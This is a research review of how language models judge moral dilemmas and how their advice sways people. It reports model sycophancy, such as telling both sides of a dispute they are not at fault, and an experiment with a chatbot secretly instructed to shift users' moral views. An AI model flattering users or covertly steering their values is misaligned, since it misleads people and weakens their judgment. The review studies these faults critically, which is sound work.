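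On the rescue task, reasoning reduced the effect of social pressure, such as emotional appeals and the user's stated preference, by an average of 65%. But on both the rescue task and BBQ, it more than tripled the effect of the worked examples, which models often treated as evidence of a hidden rule they were supposed to follow. If a company puts past decisions in its prompt as examples, a reasoning model may therefore be more likely to copy the biases in those decisions.

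### Irrelevant details and dark stories

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested material that, unlike these cues, does not recommend an answer. They were inspired by experiments in which people were more helpful near a pleasant smell, such as that of cinnamon rolls, and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower.

The team selected 30 short narratives and 30 images from psychologists' collections. Each set had ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant items. A model might read about a picnic or a foul smell before judging an unrelated case. The team left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, that might excuse someone from a duty. They tested the narratives on GPT-4.1 and three small models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. They measured the probability of each answer, which can shift without changing the verdict.

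In 680 dilemmas where both options broke some moral rule, the narratives shifted the probabilities by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. In 687 easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant narratives lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the right action by almost 30 points compared with no narrative. But compared with neutral narratives, unpleasant ones lowered it by at most 9 points in any model, so most of Llama's drop came from putting an unrelated story before the question, whatever the story's mood.

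The narrative's mood mattered more when models judged other people's behaviour. On 500 situations from the Norm Bank, the collection used to train Delphi, Gemma 3 4B's probability of answering "wrong" was 48 percentage points higher with unpleasant narratives than with no narrative, and 53 points higher than with a neutral one. On 250 Reddit disputes, the effects reached 28 points, but their direction varied by model. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made two of the small models more sensitive to it.

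GPT-4.1 consistently showed smaller effects than the other models, so these figures may be a poor guide to the largest current systems. Shaw and colleagues also concede that people can disagree about what is morally irrelevant. In one case, a small Qwen model reasoned that a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, which is a sensible consideration when predicting what the user would do but not when judging what the user should do.

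Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, used much darker material. Their 300 narratives consisted of 100 homicide stories adapted from real criminal cases and 200 everyday stories about violence, deception, invasions of privacy and the mistreatment of vulnerable people. Ten models answered questions from Moral Scenarios, part of a multiple-choice benchmark called MMLU, with and without narratives in their context.

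Yu and colleagues report average drops in accuracy of 12% to 31%. After the homicide stories, GPT-4.1-mini fell from 60.0% to 49.2% and Mistral 7B from 52.7% to 38.7%, while NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron hardly changed. GPT models and DeepSeek V3.2 erred by becoming more tolerant of mild wrongdoing, whereas Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B began to condemn harmless behaviour.

The main comparison was between negative narratives and no narratives, so it can't separate the effect of dark content from that of a longer prompt. The neutral stories in Shaw and colleagues' study show why that matters. Yu and colleagues found that first-person stories did more damage than the same stories in the third person, which suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. But the benchmark's scenarios are also in the first person, and a model given a killer's confession might treat the killer as the narrator of the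 next scenario.

### Both sides of one conflict

*Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to side with the user or accept the user's account, is hard to detect from a single moral verdict. If a model clears someone whom Reddit commenters blamed, it may be siding with the user or applying different standards from the commenters'.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, dealt with this by presenting both sides of the same conflict. They took 1,591 Reddit posts in which the forum had cleared the narrator, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's side. The model being tested had to answer "YTA" ("You're the Asshole") or "NTA" ("Not the Asshole") to each version. A model with unusual standards might blame a different person from the one Reddit blamed, but it should still blame someone. The *moral sycophancy* score is the share of pairs in which it clears both narrators:

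*S* = (1 / *N*) × Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of pairs, *a*ᵢ is 1 if the model clears the original narrator and 0 if it doesn't, and *b*ᵢ is the same for the other party. In one pair, a mother had told her daughter "you know nothing, you are young and stupid", and the daughter later refused to help her. GPT-4o told each of them she was not in the wrong. Gemini cleared the daughter and blamed the mother.

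The average score across 11 models was 48%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 15%, GPT-5 scored 22% and Llama 3 8B scored 68%. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) extended the test to DeepSeek R1 and found that reasoning reduced moral sycophancy.

The score measures more than flattery. The forced choice has no label for a conflict in which nobody is at fault, so a judge who thought both women had behaved reasonably would count as sycophantic. General leniency also raises the score. A model that answered "NTA" to a random 70% of posts would clear both sides in 49% of pairs.

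Cheng and colleagues also tried rewriting the posts in the third person. GPT-4o's score fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 67% to 68%. If the models had mainly been flattering the user, removing the user from the story should have changed the scores more. The models may instead tend to accept whichever account they receive. That would still be a serious fault in a judge, but telling a model not to flatter people may not fix it.

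The score also depends on how people reach the model. Researchers usually use an API, which lets programs send prompts to the model, while most of the public uses a chatbot's website. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compared the two in spring 2026, using 1,000 of the pairs. The table shows the moral sycophancy scores.

| Model | API | Chatbot website |
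|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Chatbot websites often add hidden instructions and other features, but Klem and Peters couldn't determine which of these caused the differences. Someone who tested ChatGPT-5.3 only through the API would have seen less than half the moral sycophancy that its website produced.

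### Rewarding good arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind tested whether a model that learned to argue well would also judge well.

A larger model extracted dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. A logic program checked that a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both, and 156 dilemmas passed. For each dilemma, a small Gemma-4 model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model then judged the arguments, comparing every pair in both orders, for a total of 56 comparisons per dilemma. If its verdict changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

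Each argument received a score *r* based on its wins and ties, with a penalty for being longer than the others. Training then made an argument more or less likely according to how it compared with the average of its seven rivals:

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (1/7) × Σ *r*ⱼ, summed over the other seven arguments

The researchers tested the model before and after training on cases it hadn't trained on.

| Measure | Before | After |
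|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that flipped when the options changed order | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Correct choice of a fable's moral | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model had become more consistent and decisive. It used "must" and "should" more often, and "because" and "although" less often. But it was still about as likely to tell both sides of a conflict that they were right, and it was worse at understanding fables. The framing figures are rough, because the model scored its own replies. A larger Gemma model flagged 54.3% of the original replies for the same fault, though the share it flagged also rose after training.

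A model can become more consistent without judging any better. For example, a model that always clears the narrator would never change its verdict when the options switch places, so its flip rate on that test would be zero, but its moral sycophancy would be 100%. Contradictory verdicts on the same case usually mean that at least one is wrong, but verdicts that agree may both be wrong. Training can also remove flips by strengthening whatever slight preference the model already had, without making that preference more reasonable.

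De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts relies on the easiest premise to use, the one in the user's prompt. They haven't tested this explanation directly, but another of their results fits it. When they put four selected examples in the original model's prompt instead of training it, order flips fell to 2.1% and moral sycophancy to 26.8%, but acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29.0%. The training experiment used one small model and a single run of each version, so other rewards or larger models might do better. It is still a clear counterexample to the assumption that a steadier model must be a better judge.

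### When a model should change its verdict

A model that never changed its verdict would also be a poor judge. If Ana adds that Ben promised in writing to pay for June whatever happened, the verdict should probably change.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, says how much a new statement should count:

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing this if the claim is true / chance of hearing it if the claim is false)

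Suppose a model starts at even odds on whether Ben made the promise. If Ana would report a promise 90% of the time when there was one and 30% of the time when there wasn't, her report multiplies the odds by 3 and raises the probability to 75%. If she would say "I feel Ben should pay" equally often either way, that remark shouldn't change the probability. *BASIL* (2025) proposes a similar measure of sycophancy, which controls for the shift that the evidence justifies. This approach works best for disputed facts, because two people who agree that Ben made the promise can still disagree about how much it should bind him after his father falls ill.

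Training or instructing a model to resist its users can also make it ignore good evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models factual questions along with a suggested answer that contradicted the model's own. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21%. When it came from a source described as trustworthy, Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time and Opus 5 still only 27%, even though the suggestion was correct in half of the questions. Instructions against sycophancy also tended to make models less likely to adopt suggestions from either source.

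Shapira and colleagues argue that people should judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. This standard is particularly useful for moral verdicts, which often have no agreed answer to check against.

Models don't seem to weigh moral arguments on their merits alone. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had eight models rate 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale and then showed them arguments for other positions. When the new position was one or two points away, the models moved 30% to 50% of the distance towards it. When it was four or more points away, they moved only 7% to 24%. Differences in how persuasive the arguments were didn't explain the pattern. Distance alone is a bad reason to discount an argument, because a model whose first rating is badly wrong needs to move the furthest.

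A fair test therefore has to include good reasons as well as bad ones. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses three kinds of prompt for factual questions. One pressures the model by asserting a wrong answer and asking "Are you sure?", another supplies real evidence in a reference note, and a third presents the same evidence as the user's own claim. For the rent dispute, a researcher could add "I really think Ben should pay" to one prompt and a copy of Ben's written promise to another. A good model would barely react to the opinion but would take the promise seriously, even if Ben was the one who mentioned it.

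## The dispute over whether models reason well about morality

Suppose that however Ana words her question, a model's answer is that Ben should pay half of his share of the June rent. The model may have weighed Ben's promise against his father's illness, or it may have learned from advice columns that compromises rarely offend anyone. Ana would get the same answer either way, but if Ben turned out to have invented the illness, only a model that had weighed the facts would be likely to change its answer for the right reason.

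*Moral performance* means giving acceptable verdicts, and *moral competence* means giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and academia argued in *Nature* that existing tests don't establish competence. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of coauthor Joshua May's employer, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes the argument. The group thinks competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. For example, a model that allocated organs for transplant would face cases that no test had covered. Its past verdicts would be a guide to those cases only if the reasons behind those verdicts still applied.

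### Why good answers may not show competence

Imitation can look like moral reasoning because models have been trained on most of the moral test questions that experts have published, along with the commentary on them. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend new questions designed to keep a model from guessing the expected answer. For example, one of their questions involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

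*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) offers some evidence that models imitate moral reasoning. The study graded 13 models' explanations by stage of moral development, a psychologists' scale that ranks appeals to principle above appeals to self-interest. The mix of stages was nearly identical across six quite different dilemmas, and some models gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices. The mismatch between reasons and choices is the more worrying result, because a person with firm principles might also explain different choices in similar terms.

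Another difficulty is that many considerations can matter. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine when it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want tests that vary both relevant and irrelevant details to see whether a model responds only to the relevant ones.

The last difficulty is moral pluralism. Norms differ between cultures and areas of life, and better test questions cannot remove the disagreement. Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may need a joint effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

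Nobody can observe competence except through performance, whether in people or in models. A teacher judges whether a pupil understands division by setting problems the pupil hasn't seen, and Haas and colleagues propose the same kind of inference for models. May told UAB Reporter that current systems probably lack moral competence but that future ones might have it.

### Cases with the facts already sorted

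A typical test case is a few sentences long, and nearly every detail in it matters. Its writer has already done part of the moral reasoning by leaving out irrelevant details. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers and found only one that gave models a raw stream of information and only three that tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more. All but one of the papers scored verdicts. Three quarters compared the verdicts with a reference answer, while 15% assessed whether a verdict was reasonable.

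In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) object that predicting people's verdicts is a different skill from moral reasoning. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger.

They therefore asked six models to name the morally relevant features of a case, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each one mattered, reach an overall judgment and identify any missing information. Lay people did the same tasks, and almost 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs.

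The first experiment used 12 cases from published collections. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any task, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five. The second used 12 new cases, which buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were significantly worse than the lay people at identifying which features mattered, and Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighting them. No model differed significantly from the lay people in explaining why features mattered or in forming a conclusion.

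To turn the comparisons into scores, Kilov and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a skill level β:

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

The lay answers have a β of 0. Claude scored −0.35 for identifying relevant features in the new cases, so assessors would prefer its answer to the lay one about 41% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.33 on the same task in the published cases, which corresponds to 58%. These differences are modest, and the models were compared with good lay answers, because the team had picked the best of several for each case.

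Professional philosophers also answered the new cases and did no better than the lay people. Perhaps training in ethics adds little in everyday cases, or perhaps lay assessors don't recognise what it adds. If they don't, their ratings of the models are doubtful too. The models may also have seen the published cases in training, so noise may not be the only difference between those cases and the new ones. Three of the six models held up on the new cases, and all six date from 2024 or early 2025. The result is therefore a good reason to test newer models on untidy cases, but weak evidence about how they would do.

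### Scoring the reasoning

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, tried to grade moral reasoning on a much larger scale. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote scoring rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas, with 23,018 criteria in total. Each rubric lists at least 20 criteria that good reasoning should meet or avoid, weighted from −3 ("critically detrimental") to +3 ("critically important"). An OpenAI model, GPT-oss-120b, judged whether each criterion was met, mostly by reading the *thinking trace*, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

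On average, the 14 models tested satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice. They satisfied only 47.9% of those about logical process, which covers how a model integrates competing considerations and justifies its trade-offs. (The paper's text gives 77.5% and 41.5%, but the scores it lists for individual models average to the higher figures.)

Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) illustrate the gap with an AI chess tutor in a summary, also titled *MoReBench*, for the company Scale AI. Students rely on the tutor so heavily that they have stopped thinking for themselves, but they might lose an important tournament if it helps them less. Gemini 2.5 Pro's response noted the harm to learning but did not go on to address the conflict. GPT-5-mini's response weighed independence against the loss of support and suggested help that adapts to the student.

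The low scores are hard to interpret because philosophers trying to reason well got only a little over half marks. To check the rubrics, Chiu and colleagues had experts write reasoning of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas. The high-quality pieces averaged 0.53 out of 1, and high-quality pieces that argued for the opposite conclusions scored 0.55, so the rubrics don't seem to favour one side of a dilemma. *Notes on MoReBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the rubrics did not reliably distinguish medium-quality reasoning from high-quality reasoning.

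Grading thinking traces is also questionable. Developers of closed models often release only a summary of the trace, and a trace may contain a plan for an answer instead of the answer. Claude Opus 4.1 met just 32.3% of the helpfulness criteria, and one of its traces contained only a plan to give a balanced analysis with practical solutions. In several model families, a smaller model outscored the largest one, perhaps because it wrote out more of its steps.

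The scores barely correlated with tests of mathematics, coding or general reasoning. Handoko and colleagues conclude that moral reasoning is a distinct ability. But the correlations would probably be weak anyway if the scores partly reflect how much a model writes down.

### The reply to MoReBench

Seth Lazar co-wrote both papers criticising the use of pre-sorted facts, but he came to think that the sceptics had overstated their evidence. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that MoReBench gave people and models different tasks. The philosophers listed everything that mattered in a case, while the models wrote ordinary analyses, which normally select a few considerations and develop them.

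Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write rubrics. On 100 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rubrics captured 83.6% of the content of the human-written rubrics, GPT-5.4's captured 88.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6's captured 89.0%. The same models' ordinary answers scored between 68 and 72 out of 100.

Four small models captured 81% to 86%. Mistral 7B, a 2023 model whose ordinary answers scored only 54.1, reached 85.7%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that even small models know most of the relevant considerations. They may be right, but a test that ranks Mistral 7B above Gemini 2.5 Pro probably misses much of what distinguishes good moral reasoning from bad. Concerns such as honesty, consent and harm to others come up in almost any dilemma. Scoring each rubric against a different case would show how much of the match comes from these common concerns.

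Across 11 models and 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the human one. However, 2,559 of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, and another 829 concerned uncertainty and the limits of one's perspective. Many of these are advice on how to write a good answer, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. In the categories for consequences, for duties and rights, and for the obligations of a role, the models added 1,448 points and the philosophers 1,330. This near tie is still impressive for the models, because Zhu and Lazar had chosen cases where the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own.

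The other part of the reply concerns the wording of the human criteria. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good responses would include and not be tied to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite the criteria that broke this rule and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. They changed 5,043 of 11,450 criteria, or 44%. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

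Scores were bound to rise somewhat under the rewritten rubrics, because a more general criterion is usually easier to satisfy. Every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points, and Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 89.9. The new rubrics would be more convincing if deliberately bad reasoning still scored badly on them. The low-quality pieces that MoReBench's experts wrote would be a good test.

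Better evidence that the wording matters comes from 5,181 pairs of similar criteria, each with one written by a philosopher and one by a model. When the judge applied both to the same answer, the answer met the philosopher's version 81.4% of the time and the model's version 89.4%. The philosophers' versions often had extra requirements, such as that an answer not only identify a consideration but also explain how it affects the overall reasoning. These requirements lower the scores, but some test the part of moral reasoning that a list of considerations leaves out.

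### Listing considerations and weighing them

A good list of considerations for the rent dispute would include Ben's promise, his father's illness, the short notice to Ana and the chance of finding a subtenant. Two models could both produce this list, with one concluding that Ben owes everything and the other that he owes nothing. Both would get full marks on a criterion such as "considers Ben's reason for leaving".

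Zhu and Lazar say their results support the claim that models can weigh conflicting considerations. They also concede that their rubrics can't properly test whether a model's recommendation is reasonable and follows from its weighing. This weakens the claim a good deal, because bad weighing often shows up only in the recommendation. A model can write that it has balanced a promise against an illness without giving the illness any weight. Zhu and Lazar also leave open whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

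A more direct test would change the strength of one consideration at a time. A researcher could give the father a broken wrist in one version and terminal cancer in another, or raise the unpaid rent from $50 to $5,000, and see whether the verdict changes in a sensible direction. Reasonable people could disagree about exactly where the verdict should change and still agree that a broken wrist excuses less than terminal cancer.

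### Agreement with average human ratings

A model could predict people's moral judgments well without being able to reason about morality. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of moral scenarios and people's average ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings, plotted against each other, fell exactly on a rising straight line.

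Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, repeated the comparison with 30 of these scenarios, four models and 374 Americans, who rated acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). With the original wording, the correlations were between 0.97 and 0.99. When Schröder and colleagues changed a few words in each scenario to alter its meaning, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64.

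The table shows three of the pairs, with average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini.

| Act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon in order to win | −2.51 | −3.80 |
| Running on the course in a marathon in order to win | 1.22 | −3.90 |
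| Rescuing an injured kitten from a tree | 3.05 | 3.78 |
| Rescuing a tree from an injured kitten | 0.80 | 3.61 |

When the wording changed, people's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The model seems to have responded to the similar wording of the sentences rather than their different meanings. Ratings from Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on psychology experiments, moved by a little over a point. The fourth model was GPT-3.5. All four are old by now, and a current model may well respond to the word "rightfully".

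The original correlations were also less impressive than they sound, because the acts were so clearly good or bad. For 21 of the 30 scenarios, a program that rated every act people approved of +1 and every other act −1 would have correlated at about 0.99 with the human averages. Ratings can also correlate highly and still differ a lot on individual cases. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the averages were almost perfectly correlated even though the model's ratings differed from people's on most scenarios and covered a much narrower range. In that paper's own experiment, models broadly reproduced some of the human patterns but attributed more prosocial and less hostile motives to a disclosure than people did.

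### Uses for each ability

The evidence is strongest for using models to list considerations in a case that someone has already described well. That would suit a hospital ethics committee that wants to check whether it has overlooked anything, or Ana before she writes to Ben. Neither needs a verdict from the model, and both can easily discard an irrelevant suggestion.

Forecasts of average ratings could help a psychologist pilot a questionnaire about familiar situations. Schröder and colleagues accept this use but want researchers to check a model against people in every new application. Forecasts would be most useful in unusual cases, but they matched people's ratings worst there.

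An agent that handles someone's email has to notice the one message in two hundred that matters morally, without anyone sorting the facts for it. The evidence on whether models can do this is mixed and comes from older models, so a developer would need to test the agent on realistic inboxes. The results on recognising missing information are encouraging but thin. Four of the six models Kilov and colleagues tested did this better than lay people in the published cases, and one did in the new cases. A chatbot with this ability could ask Ana what the lease says before giving an opinion.

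The rent-sharing app that charges Ben's card needs a model that can weigh his promise against his father's illness and choose a fair amount. No study here shows that a model can do this reliably.

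## What people do with a model's moral advice

When Ana reads that Ben should pay half and then thinks it over, her own judgment is the last check before she asks him for the money. Advisory use relies on that check, which works only if people notice a bad verdict and reject it. Researchers have run experiments to find out whether people do.

### Contradictory advice on the trolley problem

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023).

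Each participant read one of these answers and then judged either the lever case or the footbridge case. The transcripts identified the source either as ChatGPT or only as a "moral advisor". The team recruited 1,851 people in the United States but, as planned, analysed only the 767 who could identify both the advisor and the advice afterwards.

In May 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl ran the footbridge case again, and they reported the results in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). They cut the argument from some of the transcripts, leaving only the verdict, and analysed answers from 1,269 people. The table shows how many people in each experiment thought it right to push the stranger.

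| Experiment and source | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, moral advisor | 72% | 17% | 55 |
| 2022, ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| 2023, moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| 2023, ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| 2023, moral advisor, verdict only | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| 2023, ChatGPT, verdict only | 77% | 23% | 54 |

The advice reversed the majority view every time. Even the smallest gap between people given opposite advice means that at least 38 in every 100 would have judged differently had they read the other transcript. The figure is probably lower for ordinary readers, because the analysis left out everyone who couldn't recall the advice. Neither experiment had a group without advice, so we can't tell how much each transcript changed what people would have judged on their own.

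Krügel and colleagues concluded that knowing the source gave almost no protection. This may be slightly too strong, because the gap was smaller when the advice was labeled as ChatGPT's in all three comparisons, by 17, 14 and 5 points, although none of these differences was statistically significant. Even if the label helps, it doesn't stop most people from following the advice.

People also misjudged how much the advice influenced them. In the first experiment, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but the judgments they said they would have made still differed depending on which advice they had read. Asking users whether advice influenced them is therefore a poor way to find out.

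### Whether reasons make advice more persuasive

In the 2023 experiment, advice without reasons swayed people as much as advice with reasons. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find dilemmas unpleasant and take any advice as a way out.

A Russian experiment gave a different result. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people 18 dilemmas, 12 of them with advice that deliberately went against accepted moral norms. One group heard short answers from a supposed AI system (actually recordings), one heard it add a sentence or two of ethical reasoning, and one heard six actors posing as fellow participants. People conformed more to the reasoned answers than to the bare ones. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, was 0.80, which researchers usually call large. People conformed to the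 AI that gave reasons almost as much as to the human majority.

A model's reasons may sway people most when its verdict looks wrong at first, because an answer that breaks a common norm needs defending, while both answers to the footbridge case have obvious points in their favour. If so, making a model explain its verdicts, which should help people catch its mistakes, could also make a bad verdict harder to reject.

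Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people and found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's did, but that neither swayed some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

The influence can last, though the evidence for this is limited. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their views. Their ratings moved in the intended direction, whether stricter or more lenient, with effect sizes (*d*) between 0.74 and 1.58. Two weeks later the effects were larger, between 1.04 and 2.07. Conversations with a control chatbot did not change the ratings. The result needs to be replicated because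 the sample was small and it is surprising that the effects grew after the conversations ended.

### How people rate the advice

People tend to think well of models' moral writing when they don't know a model wrote it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. In each pair, GPT-4 had written one passage and a university student had written the other. The student passages were the best of those written by a pool of 68 students.

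The raters preferred GPT-4's passages overall, and found them more intelligent, trustworthy and fair, though not more compassionate. The reported effect size is large (*r* = −0.64, where negative values favor GPT-4), but it mostly reflects how consistently raters preferred the same side. The typical preference was small. On the median rater's overall score, GPT-4 won only 1.4 more of the ten pairs than it lost. After learning that a computer had written half the passages, 80% of the raters identified the computer's passage in more than half the pairs.

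*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* (The Decoder), 900 people judged advice on 50 dilemmas and rated GPT-4o's as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, while the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. Some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

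In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026), Wharton researchers Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch avoided that problem by using 20 columns published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, so that style would matter less. Their pilot study had 187 participants, including 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Participants who rated single pieces of advice found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful. Those who saw both, without knowing which was which, preferred GPT-4's in 57% of choices. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so their result is compatible with a clear preference either way.

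The main study had 642 participants. Before seeing any advice, they said they would rather consult an AI than a human expert in 27.4% of cases. Another group read both pieces of advice with the sources named and found the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases. With the sources hidden, the figure was 53.7%. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the question changed between the first two figures, from whom people wanted to consult to which text was more useful, so the increase may not mean that seeing good advice changed people's minds. The comparison between named and hidden sources is sounder, and it suggests that the AI label lowered GPT-4's share by about 7 percentage points.

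None of these studies shows that the advice was right, because they had no correct answers to check it against. Readers can prefer advice because it is fluent or fits what they already believe. In Aharoni and colleagues' example about a robbery at gunpoint, both passages condemn the robbery, so raters were comparing explanations of the same verdict. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025) was published as a reply. Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, that Appiah explained the result by saying the AI is persuasive and has found a "cultural average". Advice that reflects an average opinion will please many readers, even when a good adviser would have to tell them something unwelcome.

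### Advice that takes the user's side

Flattering advice shows how much people's ratings of advice can differ from its quality. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved of the person's behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model set up to be sycophantic or not.

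On seven-point scales, people who got the sycophantic replies felt more in the right, by 2.07 and 1.55 points in the imagined conflicts and 1.03 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.34, 1.04 and 0.49 points. In messages to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic advice, compared with 75% after critical advice. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that chose its chatbot by user ratings could easily pick the one that made users least willing to apologise.

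The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more conciliatory, and some from flattery making them less so. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Nobody knows who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm, if one accepts Reddit's verdict on them.

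### Losing the option of "I don't know"

Sometimes it is best to withhold judgment on a dispute until more facts are available. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

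In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult an AI declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. The next three experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, charged them 10 cents for each wrong one, and charged nothing for declining. In the last of these three, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

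| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI did worse than people on their own, so some of them must have given up correct answers they would have reached on their own. They were also much more confident. In Experiment 2, without payment, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

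These were questions of fact. Someone who barely remembers a film has little to go on except the AI's answer, whereas Ana already has moral views about promises and illness, so she might resist the AI's advice more. But she can't look up the correct answer to a moral question afterwards, so she may never discover that the advice was bad. Marcoccia and colleagues expect the effect wherever an AI readily supplies a confident answer, but they tested only film trivia and don't know whether the effect would be as strong if the AI were usually right.

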